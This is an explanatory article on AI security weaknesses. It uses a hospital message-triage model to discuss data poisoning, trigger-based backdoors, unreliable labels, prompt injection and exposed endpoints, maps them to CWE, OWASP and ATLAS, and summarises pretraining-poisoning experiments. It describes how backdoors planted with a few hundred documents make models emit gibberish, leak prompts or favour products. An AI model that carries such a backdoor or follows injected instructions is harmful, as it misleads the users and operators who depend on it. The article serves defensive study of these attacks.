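# Security weaknesses in AI systems: poisoned data, unreliable labels, exposed interfaces and misconfigured cloud services

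## How an AI system is built and where it can be weak

AI security is the study of how attackers can make an AI system leak information, give wrong answers or stop working, and how its owners can prevent that. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives a *model*, in effect a large file of numbers, from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The system runs on servers in a cloud account, protected by passwords, and can fail in all the ways other software fails. It can also fail because of problems in the examples it learned from, which is a newer kind of weakness.

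Reference works tend to treat attacks on machine learning separately from attacks on the platform it runs on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks that exploit the statistical side of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to older cybersecurity lists. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also leaves out the supporting infrastructure. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of attack, so it helps to follow one system from its first data to daily use.

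### A hospital's message sorter

Suppose a hospital receives several thousand messages a day through its patient portal. If nurses read them in order of arrival, someone with chest pain will eventually wait behind forty prescription renewals. So the hospital builds a model that labels each message urgent, soon or routine.

The hospital first exports three years of old messages, then adds new ones every month so that the model keeps up with new drugs and phrases. Anyone who can register as a patient can therefore write a little of the training data. They could use this for data poisoning, which is changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might, for instance, push other patients' complaints about one medicine to the bottom of the queue. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger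 is present, such as an odd phrase that sends any message containing it to the top. According to NIST, a backdoor usually requires control of both some training data and the model's later input, and a patient account gives a little of each.

People then label every old message with the answer the model should learn to give. Nurses label some of them, and a contractor's staff, paid by the piece, label the rest. Wrong labels (label noise) can come from haste, honest disagreement or malice. Someone with a login to the labelling tool can get the effect of poisoning without writing any messages, for example by marking chest pain as routine. The patient with a portal account has less control, because a nurse will probably label the planted message correctly. NIST puts attacks in which the attacker doesn't control the labels in a separate class, "clean-label" poisoning.

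Attackers can also tamper with data and labels to make a model treat a group, product or viewpoint differently, which is called bias injection. Suppose the hospital checks its model on 10,000 messages, of which 300 are in Portuguese, and tampered labels make the model misfile 60 of those 300. That is one Portuguese message in five, but overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 of a percentage point. A good average can therefore hide an attack that harms one group or favours one product. Intent affects how specialists classify such bias. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), written from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, places fairness outside security. Accidental bias would then be a quality-control problem, even though it delays patients just as much as deliberate bias.

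The hospital downloads a language model that another organisation has trained, then uses open-source libraries to train it further on the hospital's own messages. An attacker who has tampered with the downloaded model or one of the libraries can change how the finished model behaves without access to the hospital's data.

The next step is to test the model on messages that the hospital held back. If the same contractor labelled those, the same wrong answers count as right and the model passes. Testers also like to work with real data, and ENISA lists unprotected sensitive data in test environments among the causes of leaks. Spring and colleagues describe a less obvious attack at this stage, in which someone tampers with the benchmark data. This can make a model that works well seem to be getting worse, so that its owner wastes money on retraining.

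The finished model and all the messages go into cloud storage. The typical weakness is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open even though the code is sound. One wrong choice in a menu makes the storage folder readable to anyone who has its address, so a stranger can copy three years of patients' messages. If the setting also allows writing, the stranger can replace the model.

In daily use, the model runs on an inference server, software that loads it and answers requests. The nurses' inbox software sends each message to the server's API endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests, and gets a rank back. If the endpoint is open, anyone who finds it can use the model at the hospital's expense. They also gain what NIST calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. An attacker can use this access to search for wording that changes a message's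 rank, or to work out whether a particular person's message was in the training data.

The endpoint can also receive harmful input. Input validation means checking that input has a safe form before the system acts on it. Without that check, a malformed message can crash the server or, if the software has a certain kind of flaw, let the sender run commands on it. ENISA also describes "sponge" examples, which are inputs built to increase the model's computation time until the service fails. Because the hospital chose a language model, it must also consider prompt injection, in which the model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. A patient who adds a sentence telling the system to rank the message as urgent may move ahead of others in the queue.

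The same weakness can affect several stages of an AI system's life cycle. ENISA divides a model's life cycle into ten stages and lists poisoning as a threat at eight of them and data leaks at all ten. It also lists poor management of access rights as a cause of five of its thirteen threats and sub-threats, which suggests that much of AI security is ordinary access control.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, misconfiguration

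The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the US non-profit that runs several of the field's public lists, defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a particular product has a vulnerability when it contains at least one weakness that someone can exploit to do harm. For example, a faulty login check is a weakness that any product might have. If version 2.3 of the hospital's inference server lets strangers in when they send an empty password, that version has a vulnerability.

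A gang that searches the internet for such servers is a threat, and so is an employee about to delete the wrong folder. Most of the definitions under *threat* in NIST's online glossary cover any circumstance or event that could do harm through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The open storage folder is a misconfiguration. In such a case, Spring and colleagues write, there is "nothing inherently wrong with the software", but somebody has deployed it insecurely.

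Sources use these terms less consistently than this suggests. NIST's *weakness* entry lists four definitions, one of which covers only poor coding practice and would exclude the hospital's bad labels. According to a note under its *misconfiguration* entry, NIST generally counts configuration issues as vulnerabilities, but one of its validation programmes treats the two separately. ENISA lists unreliable sources of labels as "vulnerabilities", but under MITRE's usage they would be weaknesses at most. Adding up vulnerabilities across these sources would therefore combine different kinds of problems.

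Whether a flaw makes a system vulnerable also depends on the system's surroundings. Allen Householder, one of Spring's co-authors, has argued that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. In much the same way, the broken login on the hospital's server doesn't expose it to outside attackers until somebody connects its network to the outside.

Security specialists usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when a stranger reads the patients' messages. Integrity is lost when someone alters the labels or the model and a message about a heart attack is marked as routine. Availability is lost when the endpoint stops responding and the nurses go back to reading messages in order of arrival. NIST uses the same scheme for AI but calls the first category "privacy", as researchers in the area usually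 do.

The open endpoint lacks both of the usual checks, authentication and authorisation, which people often confuse. Authentication verifies who someone is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. If a billing clerk logs in with a valid password and the software then shows the clerk every patient's messages, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed.

### What CWE, CVE and CVSS record

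CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is MITRE's public list of weakness types, arranged in a hierarchy from very general "pillars" down to specific programming mistakes. CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public register that numbers individual vulnerabilities in products. The broken login in version 2.3 would get one CVE number, and its record could point to the CWE entry for that type of mistake. Spring and colleagues use the term "instance" for the level below both, a particular machine running the vulnerable product. If five hundred hospitals run version 2.3, the vulnerability still has one CVE number, and the register does not count the machines.

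The hospital's open storage folder will probably never get a CVE number. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 2026, direct the organisations that assign these numbers to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, though they have some discretion when the default is well documented and widely known. They should not treat well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorised user made as vulnerabilities. A server that ships with its login switched off may therefore get a CVE number, but one whose login an employee switched off would not, even though it is equally exposed.

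CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. In the two latest versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A vulnerability scored 9.8 on a machine that nobody can reach, for example, may matter less than one scored 6 on the hospital's endpoint. The page, last updated in 2024, also explains that the database's staff assume the worst when a supplier withholds details, so a vulnerability with no published details scores 10.0.

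The CVSS scoring system is poorly suited to flaws in machine learning. Spring and colleagues tried it on a flaw that their centre had described in a public note. Attackers can craft inputs that fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's numbers step by step. An attacker can automate the attack and carry it out over a network, without an account or any action by a user. The effects can spread from the model to whatever contains it, such as a car, so the damage to integrity and availability is rated "high". Even with confidentiality rated "none", the score is 10.0. The team suspected that this score reflected a problem with CVSS more than the severity of the flaw. CVSS calls for a "reasonable" worst case, and it is hard to say what is reasonable for an algorithm that might be used in a car or in a photo album.

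### When no line of code is wrong

If the inference server fails to check the length of a message, a programmer can correct the code and publish a new version, which removes the fault at every hospital that installs it. The damage from two hundred poisoned messages among two million can't be repaired this way. The training code ran as intended, and the model contains no line about chest pain to delete, because the effect of the bad examples is spread across its numbers. Spring and colleagues write of flaws in trained models generally that "we do not know what lines of code to change".

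Repairing the model may then mean finding and removing the bad examples and training it again. If the hospital cannot tell which examples are bad, it may have to discard everything it collected after a certain date. Until the model is repaired, the hospital can only mitigate the problem, which in security means reducing the damage without removing the cause, for example by having a nurse read a random tenth of the routine pile. There is at least one precedent for repairing the model itself. Apple addressed CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in its Face ID software, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", though it released no details.

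Experts disagree about whether flaws of this sort belong in the CVE register. NVIDIA, the chip and AI company, argues that poisoned training data looks like a vulnerability but does not fit the CVE definition, and that the real vulnerabilities are mostly in the frameworks and applications that load a model. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's working group on AI has placed a similar emphasis. However, the 2026 rules allow a number for a product that someone has modified to become malicious, including by adding a backdoor, and a tampered model that a supplier distributes could arguably qualify. Spring and colleagues applied the 2020 rules to the gradient descent flaw and found that the rules favoured giving it a number. Several analysts at their own centre still preferred to call it a weakness, partly because nobody owns the algorithm and partly because many organisations commit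 to fixing numbered vulnerabilities promptly, and nobody knew how to fix this one.

NVIDIA's position works well for the missing length check but does nothing for the two hundred messages. To find problems, security teams rely largely on scanners that match software versions to CVE numbers. Such a scanner would flag the hospital's old server but miss its poisoned model.

### What evidence can establish

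Because the registers cover the pipeline so unevenly, researchers have also had to study these weaknesses in other ways, and the different kinds of results are easy to confuse. A laboratory experiment, in which someone poisons a copy of a model and measures what happens, shows that an attack is possible but not whether anyone uses it against hospitals. Spring and colleagues complain that the research focuses on attackers who make tiny changes to an input, because the mathematics is convenient, when a real intruder with permission to alter a file can alter all of it.

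An internet scan shows opportunities for attack by counting the endpoints that responded to an unknown outsider on a given day. It can also show how common this exposure is among the systems it can recognise. A vulnerability record is also evidence of opportunity, but a growing number of records is poor evidence that the danger is growing. Speakers at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not indicate whether to fix it first, and that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

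Auditors estimate how common labelling errors are by rechecking a sample of a dataset's labels, and their results apply only to the datasets they chose. Surveys cover more organisations but depend on what those organisations know and will admit about their own weaknesses.

Case reports and decoy servers that record who attacks them are the only sources of evidence on real attackers, and only case reports can show harm to a real victim. But case reports depend on somebody noticing the incident and passing it on, and ENISA counts the failure to report incidents to response teams as a threat in itself. A hospital could use a poisoned message sorter for a year and attribute the misfiled messages to a mediocre model.

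## Published lists of weaknesses and their match with cybersecurity categories

A security team usually starts from a published list when working out what could go wrong with a system like the hospital's message sorter. Several lists now cover AI, but they overlap less than their titles suggest because their compilers worked from different material and were not all listing the same kind of thing.

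### How compilers build a list

MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces CWE to a 2006 list called PLOVER, whose compilers sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 types of flaw. They wanted to find common mistakes behind vulnerabilities in unrelated products. A list built from reported vulnerabilities seldom contains unneeded categories, but it cannot reveal problems that nobody has reported.

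For its 2021 guide, ENISA worked mainly from documents. It collected more than 200, about a hundred of them on security, and used them to extend the threat list it had published the year before. It also consulted its own working group of AI security experts. A literature review includes attacks that researchers have demonstrated but no victim has reported. It also reflects researchers' habits, including the preference for mathematically convenient attacks that Spring and colleagues criticize.

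*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the US policy research institute RAND, examines a generative AI system one component at a time. It covers the training data, tokenisation (the step that splits text into the units a model processes), the layers of the network and the interfaces that people use. For each component, it maps where and how vulnerabilities arise, which produces 31 classes in total. MITRE would call these weaknesses, since a class is not tied to one product. This method can find problems that have not yet harmed anyone or appeared in the literature. However, the number of classes depends on how finely the system is divided, so a different breakdown might have produced twelve or fifty.

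### Attacks, risks and conditions

The lists also differ in what an entry describes. MITRE distinguishes an attack, which is what an adversary does, from the vulnerability and the weakness that make it possible. Most AI lists describe attacks.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker knows and can control. Labels are one of the things an attacker may control. The taxonomy doesn't cover mistakes made by a contractor who labels too fast, because these aren't attacks, even if the resulting model is just as bad.

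MITRE's ATLAS, a knowledge base separate from CWE, catalogues attackers' techniques and groups them by their purpose in an intrusion. The description of one technique, "Poison Training Data", covers altered labels as well as altered examples. This helps someone reconstructing an incident. Someone designing a labelling process can learn from it what attack to expect, but not which feature of the process to change.

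The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes short ranked lists, including one for web applications and one for applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition of the language-model list mixes several kinds of entry. Prompt injection is an attack, "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it needs) is a design condition, and misinformation is a result. OWASP calls them all risks, which is reasonable for a list meant to get developers' attention but makes the entries hard to match one for one with CWE.

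For the hospital's contractor, ENISA's table is the most useful of these. It pairs each threat with the conditions that allow it, and it links unreliable sources of labels to the threat of label modification. The hospital can address that condition, for instance by having a second person label a sample. The table doesn't cover the open storage folder because ENISA left supporting infrastructure out of its scope. ENISA's recommended protections are broader than its list of threats. It added ordinary security controls from general standards because measures specific to machine learning "would only give a partial picture" of the work needed.

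The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that ATLAS and the OWASP list for generative AI take limited account of the AI life cycle and of agents, meaning systems in which a model takes actions for a user. Cisco, a network equipment company, was promoting its own framework, but OWASP's language-model list does group poisoning at every stage of training under one entry, which makes it hard to distinguish a tampered message from a tampered label.

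### CWE's AI view

CWE is the list that vulnerability records cite, so its treatment of AI has the most practical effect. In April 2026, with version 4.20, MITRE added *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a "view", which is a selection of entries for a particular audience. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. MITRE drew all 17 from existing entries.

Only four of the 17 are specific to AI. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle inputs modified to fool them, such as a doctored photograph. CWE-1426 covers products that don't adequately check a generative model's output. CWE-1427 is prompt injection, which MITRE defines as a fault in how a product builds its prompts, so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. CWE-1434 covers badly chosen inference parameters, such as the setting that controls how random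 a model's answers are.

All four weaknesses in the AI-specific group concern a model that is already answering requests. None covers the hospital's export of old messages or the nurses' and contractor's labels, so the group omits the half of the pipeline where poisoning happens. CWE-1434 covers wrong settings, which MITRE says typically result in "hallucinations" and unrealistic images. It does not cover who can reach a misconfigured AI service.

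The other 13 are familiar software weaknesses. They include command injection, in which outside input alters a command that the software runs, and path traversal, in which a crafted file name gets software to open a file outside its permitted folder. MITRE has also added AI examples to old entries of this kind. Cisco, which joined this work through its acquisition of Robust Intelligence, describes an example in which an attacker manipulates a model's output to inject a command.

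The two groups overlap. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* also contains three of the four AI-specific entries, including prompt injection, although MITRE describes its contents as weaknesses that are frequent in products without AI. In the notes to the view, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to distinguish common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses.

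Version 4.20 of the view omits CWE-20, improper input validation, and CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. Both omissions are more surprising than the lack of an entry for labels. MITRE may have left out CWE-20 because it has long discouraged analysts from using that entry where a narrower one applies, and the view contains plenty of narrower ones. That explanation doesn't work for CWE-306, which is specific and describes an open inference server better than any entry in the view. The view does include CWE-862, missing authorisation, so a developer who used the view as a checklist would be reminded to limit what each user can access, but not to require users to authenticate.

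MITRE expects frequent updates to the view. Its AI Working Group exists to find and fix gaps in the coverage of AI, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*.

### What version 5.0 changed

The next major release came on 28 October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces 16 new weaknesses, but one of them, CWE-1468, is a view of an existing coding guide, which MITRE lists as both a new weakness and a new view. The correct count is 15, because version 4.20 had 944 weaknesses, MITRE withdrew three, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* gives a total of 956.

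None of the 15 entries mentions training data, labels or models in its title. Six are about user sessions, such as a session that stays valid after the user logs out. Others deal with expired credentials, stale cached data, or hardware. The hospital could use some of them, since a labelling tool that keeps a contractor's session active after they leave gives an intruder a way to change labels. But the entry would describe only the faulty session, which could occur in software unrelated to labelling.

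The title closest to poisoned data is probably "Non-Equivalent Data Transformation", but it doesn't fit the hospital's case, where a person supplies a wrong label and the software stores it unchanged.

The AI-specific group kept the same four members. MITRE's comparison of the two versions shows a revised description for CWE-1039 and changed relationships for the general software group, so the selection of ordinary weaknesses in the April view may no longer be exact. MITRE also changed its entry format, partly to better represent life-cycle context, such as when a weakness arises. This could matter for AI, because ordinary software development mostly lacks the stages of collecting and labelling data. However, the new format will be of little use for unreliable labels until the list has an entry for them.

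### Filing a wrong label

In security analysis, "mapping" means assigning a CWE entry to a particular vulnerability. MITRE forbids mapping to views or categories because neither is a weakness. In *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE anticipates that people will be tempted to use the category anyway and advises them to decide first whether the weakness is unique to AI, "in which case a high-level Pillar or class might still apply", or is a general one found in an AI product.

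Suppose a worker at the hospital's contractor logs in with a valid password and marks forty chest-pain messages as routine. This attack is called "poisoning", but an analyst looking for a CWE entry has to identify the weakness that let it succeed. In this case, the hospital accepted the labels without checking whether they were right.

CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity, covers products that accept invalid data because they don't adequately verify where it came from or whether it is genuine. It doesn't fit this incident, because the labels really did come from the contractor. The hospital could sign every label cryptographically, verify every signature, and still train on forty wrong labels. CWE-345 would fit if an outsider had replaced the contractor's file with a forged one and the hospital's software had failed to detect it.

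CWE-349 is a closer match. It covers software that accepts untrusted data alongside trusted data and treats both as trusted. If the hospital considers its nurses reliable and the contractor doubtful, combining their labels in one training file fits this description fairly well. But the hospital hired the contractor because it was prepared to trust the contractor's labels, so an analyst would have to decide after the event that the source had been untrusted all along. The entry would also not cover a nurse who made the same forty mistakes.

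The analyst could also look for a fault in access control. Incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) would apply if the worker had been able to change labels on messages assigned to somebody else, but the worker changed only the labels on messages in their own queue, which they had permission to label.

The remaining option is to follow MITRE's advice and go up a level. The pillar above CWE-345 is CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", which indicates only that a protection failed. MITRE's general guidance lists overly broad entries as a common mapping problem, so an analyst who follows its advice for AI goes against that guidance. An analyst can record the weakness more accurately by describing what happened, listing CWE-349 as a loose match and explaining why.

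### Filing an open endpoint

The open endpoint is much easier to match to a category. Anyone who finds the address of the hospital's inference server can send it messages and get ranks back. CWE-306 covers software that performs no authentication for a function that needs a proven identity or uses significant resources. Running a language model uses significant resources, so the entry fits even if the answers are harmless.

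CWE-862 fits less well. It applies where software performs no authorisation check when somebody tries to use a resource. A server with no checks at all has that weakness too, but its more basic fault is that it doesn't identify its users. If the hospital added a rule about which staff may use the model but still didn't require anyone to log in, the server couldn't apply the rule.

Exposures that look identical from outside can have different causes. If the maker of the server never built a login, CWE-306 describes a flaw in the product. If the maker built one but shipped it switched off, CWE-1188 describes the cause better, because it covers insecure defaults that administrators are supposed to change. If the server was meant only for programs on the same machine but accepts connections from every network, the nearest entry is CWE-1327, "Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address". If a hospital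 employee switched the login off to get a demonstration working, CWE-306 still describes the condition, although the product is not at fault.

Under the CVE Program's rules, the employee's change would normally get no CVE number. A CVE number lets everyone who runs a product refer to the same flaw and look for the same fix. In this case, no other customer has the flaw, no new version would remove it, and only hospital staff need to act. So CWE can describe a configuration error in a live service, but there is usually no public record to attach the description to.

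### Files, inputs and folders

Existing entries fit other parts of the hospital's system well when the problem is in the software, but not when it is in the model's learned behaviour. For example, CWE-502 covers deserialisation of untrusted data. Deserialisation means rebuilding a working object from a stored file, and some file formats for models can carry instructions that run when software loads them. If the hospital downloads such a file from a stranger, CWE-502 describes the danger exactly. But CWE-502 does not cover a file in a safe format that contains only numbers, even if somebody trained a backdoor into those numbers and the model moves any message with the odd phrase to the top of the queue.

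Input validation has a similar limit. CWE-20 covers failures to check that input has the properties needed to process it safely. Examples include accepting a message longer than the server can handle or a file name where the software expected a date. Prompt injection fits this category less well, because a patient's sentence asking for priority is correctly formed English, which the endpoint should accept. CWE-1427 avoids this problem by placing the fault in how the prompt is constructed. That description is more accurate, but it doesn't give the hospital a way to distinguish a malicious request from one written by a worried patient.

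CWE-16, "Configuration", has the title that best fits the storage folder, but it cannot be used because it is a category. CWE-732 is the usable alternative. It covers permissions that let unintended people read or modify a critical resource, which describes a public folder of patients' messages very well. If the folder was public from the moment the hospital created it, CWE-1188 may describe the cause better. Both entries describe what a product does, whereas here a customer chose the setting or failed to change it.

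The table below applies the same tests to all six problems. The OWASP entries come from the 2025 editions of its lists for web applications and language models.

| Problem | Nearest CWE entries | Nearest OWASP and ATLAS entries | Fit with CWE | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | CWE-349; CWE-345 if the data is forged | OWASP: Data and Model Poisoning. ATLAS: Poison Training Data | Partial | The lasting effect on the model, and the need to retrain it |
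| Unreliable labels | CWE-349, loosely; CWE-345 only for forged labels | The same two entries, for deliberate tampering | Poor | Whether the label is correct; honest error |
| Bias injection | None for the result; CWE-349 for some routes to it | The same two entries | Poor | Which group or product the model treats differently |
| Open endpoint | CWE-306; CWE-1188 or CWE-1327 for some causes | OWASP: Authentication Failures, Unbounded Consumption. ATLAS: AI Model Inference API Access | Good | Who left it open, and what an attacker can learn by querying the model |
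| Failed input validation | CWE-20, or a narrower entry such as CWE-77 or CWE-22; CWE-1427 for prompts | OWASP: Injection, Prompt Injection. ATLAS: Exploit Public-Facing Application, LLM Prompt Injection | Good for ordinary input, partial for prompts | Any firm test of what counts as safe text |
| Cloud misconfiguration | CWE-732; CWE-1188 for insecure defaults | OWASP: Security Misconfiguration. ATLAS: attackers' actions, not the setting itself | Good description, few records | The customer's role, and how many customers made the same mistake |

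Bias injection is the weakest match because CWE has no entry for the harm itself. In the earlier example, tampered labels made the hospital's model misfile one in five Portuguese messages. An analyst may find an entry for how the attacker gained access to the labels, but the record would be the same if the errors had affected all patients equally.

### The dispute over whether AI weaknesses are new

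The division in the table roughly matches the one among experts. In its notes to the AI view, MITRE observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. It cites "AI Systems Are Software Systems", a talk on the programme of the 2026 VulnCon security conference by Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the 2020 CERT paper. It also cites an essay that Spring wrote with Christine Lai for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the essay's title describes AI as "no exception" to the rule that software must be secure by design.

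Alhajjar and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that most of their 31 classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, because they often arise from probabilistic learning, the make-up of the data and trade-offs in training rather than from definite errors in code. Many can only be partly patched. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people disclose AI vulnerabilities, goes further and argues that applying existing cybersecurity reporting methods to AI "is doomed to fail".

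Much of this conflict arises because MITRE's statement is about reports and RAND's is about classes of weakness, so neither refutes the other. Suppose people file 100 reports about AI products in a year, and 90 of them concern ordinary problems such as missing logins, unsafe file loading and unchecked commands. Those 90 reports might fall into only eight classes, while the other ten are spread over twenty new ones. Nine-tenths of the reports would then be ordinary, even though 20 of the 28 classes, or 71%, would be new.

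Each way of counting also has a bias. Counts of reports favour problems that fit the reporting system. A poisoned label seldom gets a CVE number, so counts of AI-related CVEs would make AI weaknesses look like ordinary flaws even if poisoning were common. The number of classes depends on how finely somebody divides them. CWE has more than a dozen entries whose titles begin "Path Traversal:", and most of them differ only in the pattern of dots and slashes in the file name. If RAND had divided ordinary flaws that finely, the share of new classes would have been much smaller. Counting classes also gives each one the same weight, whether attackers use it every day or have never used it.

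MITRE and RAND's researchers still differ somewhat on what makes two weaknesses the same. MITRE classifies weaknesses by insecure behaviour, and in its notes it treats behaviour that comes from data as no different in principle from behaviour that comes from design, code or configuration. On that view, CWE could add an entry for unchecked labels, and the lack of one is just a gap. RAND's researchers put more weight on where a weakness comes from and whether anyone can remove it. They acknowledge that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing also persist from version to version, so they don't treat permanence as unique to AI.

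The two sides hold similar views on repair. Spring's own team wrote about not knowing which lines of code to change in a trained model. By 2021, ENISA had taken a middle position, finding that conventional controls are very effective for information systems but need additions tailored to machine learning. It also warned that nobody had validated those additions in depth. RAND similarly calls for clear criteria for fitting AI weaknesses into existing vulnerability management.

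"Doomed to fail" therefore seems too strong. Existing categories cover the hospital's open endpoint well, and a team that waited for a new AI-specific scheme before requiring a password would be making a serious mistake. Spring's title is good advice for the server, the storage and the code that loads the model, but it is much less useful for the labels. A team could work through every entry in CWE's AI view, fix everything it found, and still not ask who had labeled chest pain as routine.

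### What a list cannot count

A list of weakness types doesn't show how often each weakness occurs or how often anyone exploits it. For example, the AI view gives path traversal and prompt injection one line each, regardless of how common they are.

MITRE's rankings of weaknesses also depend on CVE records. According to MITRE, the CWE Top 25 combines a weakness's prevalence with its average severity, and its accuracy depends on how well people have mapped CVE records to weaknesses. A separate top ten for 2025 uses CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which is better evidence of danger. Neither ranking would count incorrect data labels that have no CVE record, however common they were.

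OWASP also ranks the entries in its web list. Security misconfiguration rose from fifth in the 2021 edition to second in the 2025 edition, which suggests that OWASP's contributors take it more seriously than before. However, the list covers web applications in general, and the change in rank doesn't show how often AI services are misconfigured.

The most direct ranking for AI comes from RAND's researchers, who conclude that vulnerabilities in training data present a greater overall risk than those in any other component they examined, because poisoned or unverified data can embed weaknesses that spread to every system built on the model. Their argument is based on how such systems work, so it would hold even if nobody had ever poisoned a dataset outside a laboratory.

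## Experiments that poison training data

Researchers can test part of RAND's argument about training data by training a model from scratch with a known amount of bad text and comparing it with one trained on clean data. Several teams have done this since 2024. They agree that a very small amount of text can plant a simple behaviour, but disagree about whether an attacker needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data. The answer greatly affects how worried developers of the largest models should be.

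### How a few examples can change a model

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The training software compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's numbers to make the error a little smaller. It does this for every text in the dataset, whoever wrote it.

Genuine examples counteract most false ones. If an attacker plants fifty messages that teach the hospital's sorter to treat chest pain as routine, thousands of genuine messages about chest pain teach it the opposite. A rare trigger avoids this problem. Suppose the fifty messages all contain an odd phrase that no real patient uses, and all carry the label "urgent". Each one trains the model to associate the phrase with that label. Because no clean message contains the phrase, the two million in the training data do little to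 reverse this, and another two million would make little difference.

How much clean data counteracts a poisoning attack depends on the attack's aim. Some attackers want to degrade the model on everything, for instance by flipping labels. Others target one input, such as a particular patient's messages or a single factual question, and try not to affect the rest. A backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that backdoors leave accuracy on clean data intact. The owner's ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to reveal one.

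Clean training data counteracts an attack that degrades the whole model, so researchers measure how the attack's effect varies with the share of data poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched language models, some on clean text and some with a fraction ε of their tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on fresh clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 100 means, loosely, that the model gave the average token a probability of 1%. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results.

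Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should generally be 2 in a smooth training problem. A small dose of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and near those values the error grows with the square of the distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. In the team's language models, however, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

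Their explanation uses a simplified linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and the training procedure limits how much any one example counts. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, a is q/(q + 2) when the model grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 4, a is 0.67 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the poison would then reduce the damage about 5-fold or 32-fold, respectively, instead of 100-fold.

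### Early work on pretraining

Developers usually build a chatbot in two steps. Pretraining teaches the model to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Later training on selected examples turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can tamper with web text more easily than with the selected examples, so it matters whether a behaviour planted during pretraining survives the later training.

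In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had replaced with poison. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat the user's prompt (which may contain private information), and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, which needed no trigger, made the model favor one product over another or make false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas.

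After further training on clean examples, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The prompt-repeating attack and the false preferences also survived. The attack on safety did not, since the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers. They often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and the team suspected that they were not capable enough to learn the full behaviour. Ordinary further training, which requires no extra work from developers, stopped only one of the four attacks, and that attack might have survived in a more capable model.

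The team also tried the gibberish attack with less poisoned data and found a clear, lasting effect at 0.001% and above. They thought that a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish, but that most filters would miss the product preferences, which were in normal English. They did not test either prediction. Because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect depended on the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens.

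### 250 documents at every size

A larger study the following year did separate them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) came from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the smallest had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens.

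The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model that produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. The researchers trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

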